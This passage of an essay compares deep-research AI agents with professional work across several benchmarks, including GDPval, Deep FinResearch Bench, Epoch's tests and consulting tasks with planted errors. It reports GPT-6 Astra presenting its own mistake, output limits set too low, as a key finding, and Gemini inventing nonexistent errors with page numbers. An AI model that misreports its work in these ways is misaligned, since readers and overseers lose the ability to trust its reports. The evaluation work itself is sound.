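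Agents can also reach correct answers despite making errors along the way. MiroThinker-30B, a smaller open model, made a technical error in 72% of its steps on GAIA, often by using the wrong tool, and still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On another short-answer test, GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, although Yu and colleagues' judge found only 19 searches free of errors. At least 22 correct answers therefore came from searches the judge had faulted, most often for stopping too early. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but stopping early can also be efficient.

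On Yu and colleagues' other short-answer tests, the share of error-free searches differed from accuracy by no more than five percentage points. They treat this as support for their error types, but the judge had the correct answers while grading and may have been more likely to mark faults when the agent was wrong. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) sets the more useful task of finding the harmful errors in a log that also contains failed searches and useful exploration. In the cargo-bike memo, the harmful error is the missing word in the plan.

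For many clients, a correct and well-sourced report is enough, however the agent produced it. A record of how the agent did the research also matters when someone else must be able to audit or repeat the work. Medical researchers who write systematic reviews, for example, are expected to publish their search strategies, and the CFA Institute's standards require investment analysts to keep records that support their recommendations.

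A record of the agent's searches is especially important when the agent reports that something doesn't exist. If it finds no lawsuits against a supplier during due diligence, there is usually no page to cite. The client needs to know which court databases the agent searched, under which company names and for which years, because an agent that searched one database under an old company name could write the same sentence as one that searched them all.

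## Comparing agents with what professionals produce

Even if a memo has good scores, sound citations and a complete research log, the cargo-bike company can't tell whether a consultant would have done better. To find out, an evaluator needs either a consultant's memo or the standard the company would apply to one.

Suppose a consultant and an agent both write the memo, and both size the market with the wrong count, the one that includes bikes without a motor. An expert who doesn't know who wrote which memo prefers the agent's because it covers more competitors. A grader using one rubric for both gives the agent 80% and the consultant 70%. The company's manager notices the wrong count and sends both back. All three verdicts can be right, because the blind comparison shows which memo is better, the shared rubric shows where they differ and by how much, and the manager's acceptance threshold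 shows whether either is good enough to use.

### GDPval's blind comparisons

The best-known blind comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which experts compared AI models' work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, but the method gives GDPval unusual breadth.

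The experts who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years' experience in their occupations. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable based on the expert's real work. Other experts reviewed each task about five times, and the writers revised it between reviews. A professional needs about seven hours for a typical task. One task is to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim from the notes of two field investigators.

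A different expert from the same occupation graded the work by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI used 220 of the 1,320 tasks, ran each model three times on each task, and had three people grade every result. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable was the AI's because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

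In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger and would probably score higher.

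Because ties count in the model's favour, 50% is not the point at which a model equals a professional. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers would each have a win-or-tie rate of

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

With 14% ties, that is 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above it, so graders really did tend to prefer its work.

GDPval tested general models with web search and other tools, not deep-research products. It is still relevant to research reports because Brand and Burnham found that more than half of its tasks depend on research.

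### Why a winning report may not be usable

With a win rate of 74%, almost any share of the work could be usable. The graders ranked the deliverables, and the win rate doesn't record whether they would have accepted the winner. A deliverable with a serious error can win if the other has one too, and an excellent deliverable that a client would have paid for can lose to one that is also excellent.

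Appearance may also affect which work graders prefer. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a general prompt that told it to check its work and inspect the layout of its files. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points. It also asked for correct content, so better appearance may not explain the whole gain. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether graders judged as a paying customer would or went by superficial qualities. A grader who carefully compares two memos for an hour may still not discover that a sales count includes the wrong bikes.

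The tasks are also more neatly defined than most jobs. Each request supplies the full context, and the model gets one attempt without asking questions. When OpenAI removed some of the context, the results got worse. The cargo-bike company's request leaves the agent to discover that a subsidy exists, whereas a GDPval request might well mention it. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast for a period that has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can look up what happened has an advantage over the professional who had to predict it.

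AI agents scored much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Its evaluators decide, from a client's point of view, whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The top score was 4% in February 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Most of the gap between the two tests probably comes from the type of work, because the freelance projects are mainly design, animation and video, and took people 29 hours on average. A claim that AI matches professionals therefore needs to specify the type of work.

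Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, made the broader criticism that GDPval was failing as an early sign of automation, because models had reached the human level on it while AI's economic effects remained muted. Slow adoption weakens this argument, since it could hide a real gain in ability. Patwardhan and colleagues had already noted that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

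### Grading analysts and agents on the same scale

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to published investment reports and to reports by deep-research agents. Researchers in JPMorganChase's AI research group released the benchmark in April 2026. They collected 100 analyst reports from two financial firms, covering 25 large American companies in two quarters of the 2025 financial year. Four agents then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers had a model describe how each firm structures its reports and gave the agents that description.

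An LLM judge, GPT-5, rated the writing and analysis from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on four qualities. Comprehensiveness includes covering the measures that matter in a given industry. The score for assumptions depends on whether a report states its premises, justifies them and tests what happens if they are wrong. Coherence covers consistency and flow, and depth covers causes, counterarguments and advice an investor can act on. These are the results for one of the two firms:

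| Author | Comprehensiveness | Assumptions | Coherence | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 2.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.73 | 2.84 |
| Gemini | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.31 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| OpenAI | 2.00 | 1.45 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 2.02 |
| Grok | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.02 |

The analysts scored higher than the agents on everything except assumptions, where Gemini did slightly better than the analysts and Perplexity tied with them. All four agents were 2025 products (OpenAI's used the o3 model, for example), so the size of the gap is out of date.

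Haque and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because it agreed with financial experts on 80% of pairs of reports, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4. They checked this only on the agents' reports, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 compares human and AI writing fairly. But earlier studies found that LLM judges tend to favour AI text, which would have helped the agents here, so the analysts' lead is probably real.

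#### Forecasts and share prices

Investment reports also contain predictions, and these need no judge. Haque and colleagues compared forecasts of company results with the actual figures. For $n$ companies with forecasts $F_i$ and actual values $A_i$, the average error is

$$\text{SMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i - F_i|}{(|A_i| + |F_i|)/2}$$

If an analyst predicts revenue of $110 million and the company reports $100 million, the error is 10/105, or 9.5%. Lower is better:

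| Forecast | Analysts | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6% | 18.7% (Grok) |
| Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | 6.6% | 10.8% (Grok) |
| Operating income | 5.3% | 16.8% (OpenAI) |
| Net income | 7.4% | 14.3% (Grok) |
| Free cash flow | 51.9% | 9.5% (Gemini) |
| Earnings per share | 27.6% | 27.2% (Gemini and Grok) |
| **Overall** | 17.1% | 17.5% (Grok) |

The analysts were much more accurate on revenue and most measures of profit, but much less accurate on free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. Their overall lead over Grok is too small to mean much. A simple average of the six rows puts Grok ahead, with an average error of 17.1% compared with 18.3% for the analysts.

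On share prices the agents often did better. The researchers treated a target at least 10% above the current price as a recommendation to buy, and one at least 10% below as a recommendation to sell. If a share costs $100 and the target is $115, the recommendation is to buy. A price of $108 six months later means that the direction was right but the share missed its target, with an error of 6.5%. After six months, the results were:

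| Author | Target reached | Average error in target | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 40.0% | 30.2% | 53.3% |
| OpenAI | 46.2% | 27.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini | 57.1% | 28.0% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity | 56.4% | 19.1% | 71.8% |
| Grok | 44.1% | 49.3% | 61.8% |

The analysts' errors did cancel out best. Their targets were only 3.6% too high on average, whereas Grok's were 25.1% too high.

This is weaker evidence of skill than the table suggests. Each author has at most 50 reports, and those that recommend holding a share don't count. With 30 recommendations, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Shares also tend to rise and fall together, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

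The agents may also have benefited from hindsight. They wrote their reports after the analysts had published, and in some cases after the company had announced its results. They were told to use only earlier information, and nearly all the sources they cited were early enough. But an agent can read or remember a later figure without citing it. Later figures would have helped the agents, so this possibility casts doubt on their success with cash flow and share prices, but not on the analysts' lead on revenue and profit.

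#### Checking the claims

Haque and colleagues also checked whether cited pages supported the agents' claims. OpenAI had the highest share of supported claims, at 86.0%, followed by Perplexity (75.6%), Gemini (69.6%) and Grok (53.2%). Gemini ranked third on this measure, although its reports were rated the best. The researchers assessed the analysts' reports separately, so this comparison doesn't include a figure for them.

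### Epoch's standard for its own staff

Neither test shows whether an employer would use the work. To find out, Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job at Epoch and judged whether he would use the results. One task was to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in a survey, with the data supplied. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, but so many small errors remained that he preferred to start again. The agents failed the other two tasks too. He estimated a 5% chance that AI would be able to write such an article to his satisfaction by the end of 2026.

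In October 2026, Epoch ran a larger test in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt, and no human help.

The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye say in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Epoch would have rejected or revised any of these outputs if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. Fable 5.1, for example, had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed too much into a chart that a human designer kept simple.

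The most serious error that Hong and colleagues describe came in a pilot experiment. While testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. As with the wrong sales count in the cargo-bike memo, an early mistake became the conclusion, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

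Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track what AI still can't do, but it leaves only tasks that AI fails. If the chart task had stayed in with a score of 100%, the average across 12 equally weighted tasks would have been about 68%, with one acceptable result.

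*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported hand-graded results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's average of about 82%. The two models share the top of Epoch's general index of AI capability, so the index was a poor guide to which would do Epoch's work better.

Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so an organisation can have more than one acceptance threshold. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is risky to let an agent decide when its report is ready.

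### What a partial score means

An agent that scores 65% may have met only the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job or that 65% of its reports are usable. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Small gaps also add up when a report has to meet every criterion, as they do when a memo needs 20 separate facts. If the criteria are independent and equally hard, the pass rates are:

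| Average share of criteria met | Reports that pass all 10 | Reports that pass all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

In practice more reports would pass, because failures tend to cluster and a sensible manager would overlook a few minor ones. But the table shows why scores can improve a lot before anyone is willing to hand over the work. A rise from 65% to 82% barely changes the number of reports that pass all 20 criteria, while a rise from 95% to 99% more than doubles that number. Hong and colleagues similarly expect the economic effect to grow as AI reaches the threshold on more tasks.

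### When a rejected draft still saves time

A manager who sends a memo back may still have gained something from it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the savings under a simple procedure, in which an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, tries again if it isn't good enough, and eventually does the work without AI. Suppose each draft has a chance $p$ of being acceptable, reviewing one takes $r$ hours, and doing the whole task takes the expert $H$ hours. If the drafts are independent and waiting for the model costs nothing, the expected time with up to $n$ drafts is

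$$E = r\,\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} + (1-p)^n H$$

The first part is the time spent on reviews, and the second is the chance that every draft fails multiplied by the time needed to do the task. With $H = 7$, $r = 1$ and $p = 0.3$, trying one draft lowers the expected time to 5.9 hours, and allowing up to three lowers it to 4.6. If $p$ is only 0.05, allowing up to three raises it to 8.9 hours. The procedure saves time whenever $p$ is greater than $r/H$, which is 14% here, so AI can be worth using even if most of its drafts fail.

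Epoch's results suggest that $p$ was close to zero for its tasks, at least with one attempt. But an expert can repair a draft instead of throwing it away. If the cargo-bike memo needs one hour of review and three of repairs, the company still saves three of the seven hours. This can go wrong, as it did with Ho's article, where he spent time on 40 comments and then wanted to rewrite the piece anyway. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every serious error. Someone caught the error in the pilot experiment by checking why the runs had failed, which takes longer than reading a tidy report.

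*GDPval* estimates the savings for such scenarios rather than measuring them in people at work. Hong and colleagues accept that their models' outputs can help, but stress that a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

### One employer's standard

Epoch's tests cover 11 tasks at one organisation that specialises in studying AI. Its staff care about chart design and careful interpretation, and another employer might accept plainer work or insist on things Epoch ignores. Ho wrote of his own trial that he couldn't say much about jobs unlike his. GDPval covers many occupations but, unlike Epoch's tests, has no real employer deciding whether to use the result.

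The size of Epoch's test matters more for the average score than for the finding that no output was acceptable. A few more tasks could easily move a 65% average by several points. They would also show whether the complete failure is typical of research work or due to which tasks Epoch kept.

Freelance marketplaces let evaluators use many clients' standards instead of one. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the marketplace Upwork tested agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had completed to the client's satisfaction. Experts wrote five to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and sorted them by importance. Work that missed a critical criterion counted as incomplete, however well it did on the rest. This rule is closer to how a client decides whether to accept work than an average score is.

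### Measured and assumed human baselines

Professional work can also score poorly. The analysts' reports in *Deep FinResearch Bench* came from established firms that sell research and had presumably approved them for publication, yet the reports averaged 2.84 out of 4, below "good", and 1.91 for assumptions, below "fair". A rubric's standard can therefore be higher than the one professionals meet, and an agent that fails it may still be no worse than the people it would replace.

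A score of 100% is the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but it doesn't show how often their first drafts meet it. Ho says he usually gets plenty of comments on his own drafts, whereas the models in the October test got none. "Rejected or revised" also combines two very different outcomes, since revision is a normal part of writing a report.

The tests differ in how much they establish about human work:

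| Source | Human standard | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | One professional's deliverable per task | Measured by blind expert choice |
| Haque and colleagues | Published analyst reports | Measured with an LLM judge and later financial results |
| Center for AI Safety | A paid freelancer's deliverable per project | Measured by human evaluators |
| Hong and colleagues | What Epoch expects of its staff | Mostly assumed, with human work as an example |

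GDPval measures a human baseline, but it compares each AI deliverable with the work of only one professional, so a win over weak work counts as much as a win over strong work. Two experienced consultants given the cargo-bike request would write different memos, and the company might accept only one of them. To find the human pass rate, an evaluator would need several people to complete the same request and a manager to judge all the memos without knowing which came from the agent.

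## Tasks built on client files and conflicting documents

A consultant hired to write the cargo-bike memo would probably first ask for the company's files. Suppose the company sends a cost spreadsheet, some board minutes and a few emails. The spreadsheet lists the cost of shipping a bike as €90, but the warehouse reported in an email that the carrier raised its price to €140 in March. The minutes show that the board has ruled out leasing premises abroad. The request includes neither the price rise nor the board's decision.

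Unlike in research on the open web, an agent can't have memorised the company's shipping cost and won't find it on a leaked answer page. The only evidence is in the folder, so the agent can't look for an independent source. It can't compare the reputations of two publishers either, because both figures come from the same company. It has to work out which figure is current and notice that the minutes limit what it can recommend.

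Mercor (2026) reports that the best agents completed fewer than 25% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, its test of legal, consulting and banking work, and only 40% when they had eight tries. Many agents failed because they couldn't handle ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of the context.

### Consulting tasks with planted errors

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) describes a benchmark of 70 management consulting tasks written by experts. Deccan AI released the benchmark in May 2026. Each task comes with two to four client files, such as spreadsheets, PDFs and Word documents, and the researchers put errors into the files on purpose.

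Some of the planted errors imitate ordinary human mistakes, such as tables in different units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. Others make a shortcut look reasonable, for example by giving a plain average where the agent needs a weighted one. A consultant with more than 15 years' experience reviewed all the tasks for realism.

In one task, a fashion company has to choose between a fixed shipping contract and the spot market, where it also pays for fuel. It ships 4,500 containers a year from Shenzhen to Rotterdam, and each uses 1.8 tons of fuel. A policy file gives a fuel price of $400 per ton, but that is only a placeholder, and the policy requires the agent to look up the current market price. The solution assumes $620:

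| | Fuel at $400 | Fuel at $620 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot market, without fuel | $4.95 million | $4.95 million |
| Fuel | $3.24 million | $5.02 million |
| **Spot market total** | $8.19 million | $9.97 million |
| **Fixed contract** | $9.90 million | $9.90 million |
| Cheaper option | Spot market | Fixed contract |

Another task resembles the cargo-bike memo. An Indian maker of car parts wants to know whether it can win 10% of the EU market in five years, and a note in its spreadsheet limits it to exports. An agent that overlooks the note may answer yes and recommend a local factory or a joint venture. In the solution, the answer is no, because exports could bring in an estimated 1,300 to 3,050 crore rupees, well short of the 4,350 crore target.

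### How the benchmark accepts or rejects a response

Responses get an average of 14.9 yes-or-no checks each, such as whether the response gives the fixed contract's cost as exactly $9.9 million. A former consultant also grades each response from 0 to 3, where 2 is adequate and 3 is excellent, on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format.

Let $r_i$ be the five grades, $\bar{r}$ their average and $V$ the percentage of checks passed. The combined score gives equal weight to the checks and the grades, but falls to zero if any grade is 0:

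$$\text{score} = \left(0.5\,V + 0.5 \times \frac{\bar{r}}{3} \times 100\right) \times \mathbf{1}[\min_i r_i > 0]$$

The decision to accept a response doesn't use this score. It has three conditions:

$$\text{accept} \iff \min_i r_i > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \bar{r} \geq 2.5 \ \text{ and } \ V \geq 80\%$$

Suppose the cargo-bike memo gets grades of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 and passes 85% of its checks. Its average grade is 2.0, so its score is

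$$0.5 \times 85 + 0.5 \times \frac{2.0}{3} \times 100 \approx 75.8$$

The memo still fails, because its score of 2.0 is below the required 2.5. A response that is adequate on everything gets 10 of the 15 points. Because grades are whole numbers, passing takes at least 13 points, which requires at least three grades of "excellent".

A rejected response can score higher than an accepted one. A memo that earns 12 points and passes every check scores 90 but fails, while one that earns 13 points and passes 80% of the checks scores 83.3 and succeeds.

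### Few accepted responses

Asthana and colleagues tested three agents once on each task:

| | o3 Deep Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Average score | 61.4 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| Average grade (0–3) | 1.89 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| Responses with a grade of 0 | 10.0% | 41.4% | 30.0% |

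The acceptance rates come from 11, 9 and 9 responses, so they give no reason to prefer any agent. o3 and Claude do differ in average score, but about half of the gap comes from the rule that a single 0 reduces the whole score to 0.

The checks alone would have let through about twice as many responses. Of the 210 responses, 59 passed at least 80% of their checks, but 30 of those failed on the experts' grades. The grading standard is strict, since 13 of the 30 had no grade below adequate. Even if adequate grades had been enough, though, only 42 responses (20%) would have met both requirements.

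None of the three agents produced an acceptable response on 45 of the 70 tasks. A firm that ran all three and could recognise good work would have had a usable response on the other 25, or 36%. The expected percentage would be the same if the agents succeeded independently of one another, so there doesn't seem to be a group of easy tasks that they all get right.

The agents also had different strengths. These are their average scores by the ability that each task was meant to test:

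| Ability | Tasks | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to permitted sources | 13 | 55.5 | 38.1 | 47.3 |
| Filtering out irrelevant material | 18 | 71.6 | 36.3 | 61.7 |
| Following a strict format | 18 | 59.1 | 12.8 | 68.0 |
| Working out unstated steps | 13 | 46.7 | 65.0 | 19.5 |
| Avoiding small errors that change the answer | 8 | 77.1 | 50.3 | 59.7 |

Claude sometimes put its answer in the chat when the client had asked for a file, which may explain part of its very low score on formats. Some of Gemini's low scores came from software problems. It repeatedly wrote the same faulty code for making tables in Word documents, even when its research was good.

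### Problems with the consulting results

One expert graded each response, and a second expert checked whether those grades were defensible. Because the second expert saw the grades before judging them, there is no measure of agreement between independent graders, such as Cohen's kappa. Acceptance can depend on a single point, so another grader might easily have decided some cases differently.

The agents also had different set-ups. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini were deep-research products, while Claude was an ordinary model with web search. The graders' comments suggest that Claude failed to read the client's files on 27 tasks, compared with 3 for o3 and 4 for Gemini. In an earlier version of the experiment, o3 failed to read them on 20 tasks. Some of Claude's failures may therefore be due to how it was connected to the files. All three models are also well behind the best models of late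 2026.

The paper contains unintentional errors. In one task, the agent must calculate a manufacturer's yearly costs in crores of rupees (one crore is ten million). The spreadsheet lists a cost of 110 rupees per unit, including 7 rupees of overhead that the agent should exclude, according to an appendix in another file. At 103 rupees each, 1.5 million units cost 154.5 million rupees, or 15.45 crore, but the published solution gives 154.5. If the checks use the same figure, an agent that calculated correctly would fail them.

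A small change in the price of fuel can also reverse the answer to the shipping task. The fixed contract is cheaper only if fuel costs more than about $611 per ton, and according to the paper, the price moved between roughly $600 and $650 in mid-2026. At $605, the spot market would have been the right choice. A consultant would probably tell the client that the two options cost nearly the same.

The paper's main results table and its table of reweighted scores both rank o3 first and Claude last, but its text says that Claude stays ahead of Gemini and o3 whatever the weighting.

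### Correct calculations from the wrong inputs

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on longer assignments. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that would take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each task has about 19 files of real but anonymised data and about 84 criteria for grading the result, the process and the agent's judgement. *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* describes a similar test that involved 175 bankers and tasks of up to eight hours.

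One *DeepFinance* request reads like a hurried message from a boss. An investment committee is meeting that afternoon to discuss buying a company called Corliss. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million if two new parts go into production. The boss wants to know what this would cost and what price to propose. The request comes with 18 files, including ledgers, contracts, emails and a chat log.

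The answer depends on two decisions that the message doesn't mention:

- **Whether to count income from the new parts.** Both need the same approval, which has a 95% chance, and each then has a 90% chance of passing its own trial. The chance that both go into production is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%. The buyer's pricing rules require 80%, so the valuation leaves them out.
- **When to complete the deal.** The buyer can choose the date. If it waits until 1 April 2026, the shareholders divide the money differently, and the price needed to satisfy one group of them falls from $52.06 million to $50.80 million.

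The solution is therefore to offer $50.80 million in cash, with no later payment. Hahn and colleagues report that on one acquisition task, evidently this one, frontier models missed the $1.25 million saving from moving the date in every attempt. Several agents noted that the buyer could choose the date, but none calculated how much that would save.

Like the agent that used the count of 40,000 cargo bikes, agents in other tasks calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. They used the wrong earnings figure to work out how much a company could borrow. In a task on drug royalties, they applied all the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out a sales channel.

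The best of 22 model configurations met 57.6% of the criteria, averaged over ten attempts per task:

| Model | Criteria met | 95% interval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | 49.5–66.2 | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | 46.2–64.4 | $8.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.6% | 46.0–63.9 | $6.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3% | 46.9–62.2 | $1.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.6% | 40.7–51.3 | $12.02 |

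The top four are too close to rank, so GPT-6.1 Sol looks like the best value. Fable 5.1 finished sixth and cost the most, although it had tied with GPT-6 Astra when Epoch tested both against the standard it uses for its own staff.

One early mistake can make an agent fail many criteria. If 30 of a task's 84 criteria depend on one earnings figure, an agent that gets only that figure wrong scores 64%. A score near 58% could therefore come from one or two bad inputs or from dozens of separate mistakes, and the first kind of report would be much easier for a manager to repair. Hahn and colleagues warn against counting failed criteria as separate errors.

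They also turned off the tool that lets an agent ask the user a question, so that every run could finish unattended. A human analyst who was unsure which earnings figure to use could ask. The results therefore show how well agents guess what an unclear request means, but not whether they would ask when they should. There is also no score for human analysts on the same tasks.

### Hidden facts in company files

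*DRBench* (2025), from ServiceNow Research and several Canadian institutions, measures how many of the important facts in a company's files an agent includes in its report. It is a different test from the Wikipedia-based DRBench Pro. Each of its 100 tasks has an invented company, an employee with a question, and a collection of files, emails and chats. Language models wrote most of this material, and people checked it. The tasks contain 1,093 facts that the agents should report, most of them hidden in the companies' files and some on public web pages. The files also contain plausible facts that don't help answer the question.

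If a task has $n$ relevant facts, the LLM judge reads only the first $n + 5$ findings in the report, and

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant facts that appear in the first } n+5 \text{ findings}}{n}$$

The limit on findings stops an agent from getting full marks by copying out all the files. For a task with 11 relevant facts, the judge reads only the first 16 findings. An agent that reports five of the facts in those findings scores 45%, even if it mentions more later. When four people repeated the judge's work on 264 findings, they agreed with it 91.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68.

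OpenAI's deep research agent, using GPT-5 and given all the files directly, did best. Its reports contained 42% of the relevant facts. They scored 93% for quality, even though completeness was one of the six qualities the judge rated. A manager reading one would have had little reason to suspect that more than half of the relevant facts were missing.

Recall doesn't show whether an agent overlooked a fact or read it and left it out. Recall also depends on how the agent gets its files. When *DRBench*'s own agent had to find them in the company's chat and storage apps, its recall fell from 38.9% to 36.5% with GPT-5 and from 31.0% to 22.6% with the weaker DeepSeek V3.1. Another agent, which used GPT-4.1 and could work only through a web browser, found about 1% of the facts and spent much of its time clicking on irrelevant files.

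The agents were also bad at identifying what was missing from the files. One question was how a grocer could benefit from FSMA 204, an American food-safety regulation. The company's files don't mention it, so the agents needed to look it up. They instead searched for general phrases such as "food safety best practices", and none found the regulation. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

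*DRBench* doesn't test whether agents can resolve conflicts between documents, because the people who checked its files tried to keep contradictions out. An agent could therefore do well on *DRBench* and still use the old shipping cost for the cargo-bike memo.

### Problems the client did not ask about

Clients can also leave out the most important question. In October 2026, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) benchmark series added a tax test, DAYJOB: Tax. In one task, a woman called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can usually avoid tax on up to $250,000 of profit if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

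Both dates meet this rule, and an agent that says so answers the question. But the five-year period moves with the date of the sale. For a sale at the end of August 2027, it starts in August 2022, exactly two years before Anna moved out. If she sells later than that, she could lose the tax break. OpenAI's Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time.

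Sometimes the files contradict what the client believes. One company thinks it operates only in Alabama, but its job records show crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in all of them. An agent has to recognize, without being told, that the job records are evidence about tax.

DAYJOB: Tax has 50 tasks with a median of 30 files each. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts per task, as in Anna's case, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the order could easily be due to chance.

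Surge AI sells training data and the work of human experts to AI developers, so it benefits when a test shows that models still have a lot to learn. This doesn't make Anna's deadline less real, but the company chose the 95% threshold, which produces more striking results than 80% would.

It is also hard to decide which unasked questions an agent should answer. Anna's deadline is worth a sentence because house sales are often delayed and the loss could be large. A rubric that required every possible warning would encourage agents to write pages of them, and Anna might miss the important one.

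### Do planted errors reflect real work?

Planted errors make grading easier because whoever planted them knows where they are and what the right answer is. The errors in the consulting benchmark are also believable, since companies do leave old prices in policy files and explain important exceptions in footnotes.

The requests are less realistic, because some reveal the trap. The request in a call-centre task says the reported benchmarks may be misleading and the agent must reconstruct the true ones. It also tells the agent to end with a particular sentence, which contains the solution's recommendation. The manufacturing request says hidden adjustments may appear in notes, footnotes or appendices. Few clients know their files well enough to write such a warning, and those who do would probably correct the files.

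Planted errors may also favor overly suspicious agents, because an agent loses nothing by distrusting every set of files if they all contain an error. Suppose an agent flags 90% of files with a serious error and 10% of files without one. If all 100 files in a test have a serious error, every flag is correct. If only five do, the agent raises four or five correct flags and nine or ten false ones.

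Checking the alarms might still be worthwhile for a client. Checking 14 of them at 20 minutes each takes less than five hours, and a missed error could lead the company into the wrong market. False alarms do more damage when the agent changes a figure without telling anyone. A careful consultant who found two shipping costs would use €140, mention the €90 and ask the company to confirm, but a check that looks for a single number gives no credit for asking.

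An agent asked to find errors may invent some. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 60 academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Some were absurd, such as replacing "supply chain" with "dolphin choir". The model found 18 of 30 errors in two small batches, but only 4 of 144 in batches of eight papers. In the larger batches, it also reported errors that didn't exist, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. The model had evidently inferred what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

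This student project tested one older model, which had to fetch the papers from the web and may have failed to open some. The model found 9 of 12 absurd errors but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, such as "robust" changed to "fragile". The samples are too small to prove much, but a client's files are most likely to contain plausible errors like these reversals.

A model may correctly flag an error that isn't in the answer key. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models flagged many supposed errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers found that most of these were real mistakes in the original papers. A benchmark that penalised every unexpected flag would therefore penalise some correct findings.

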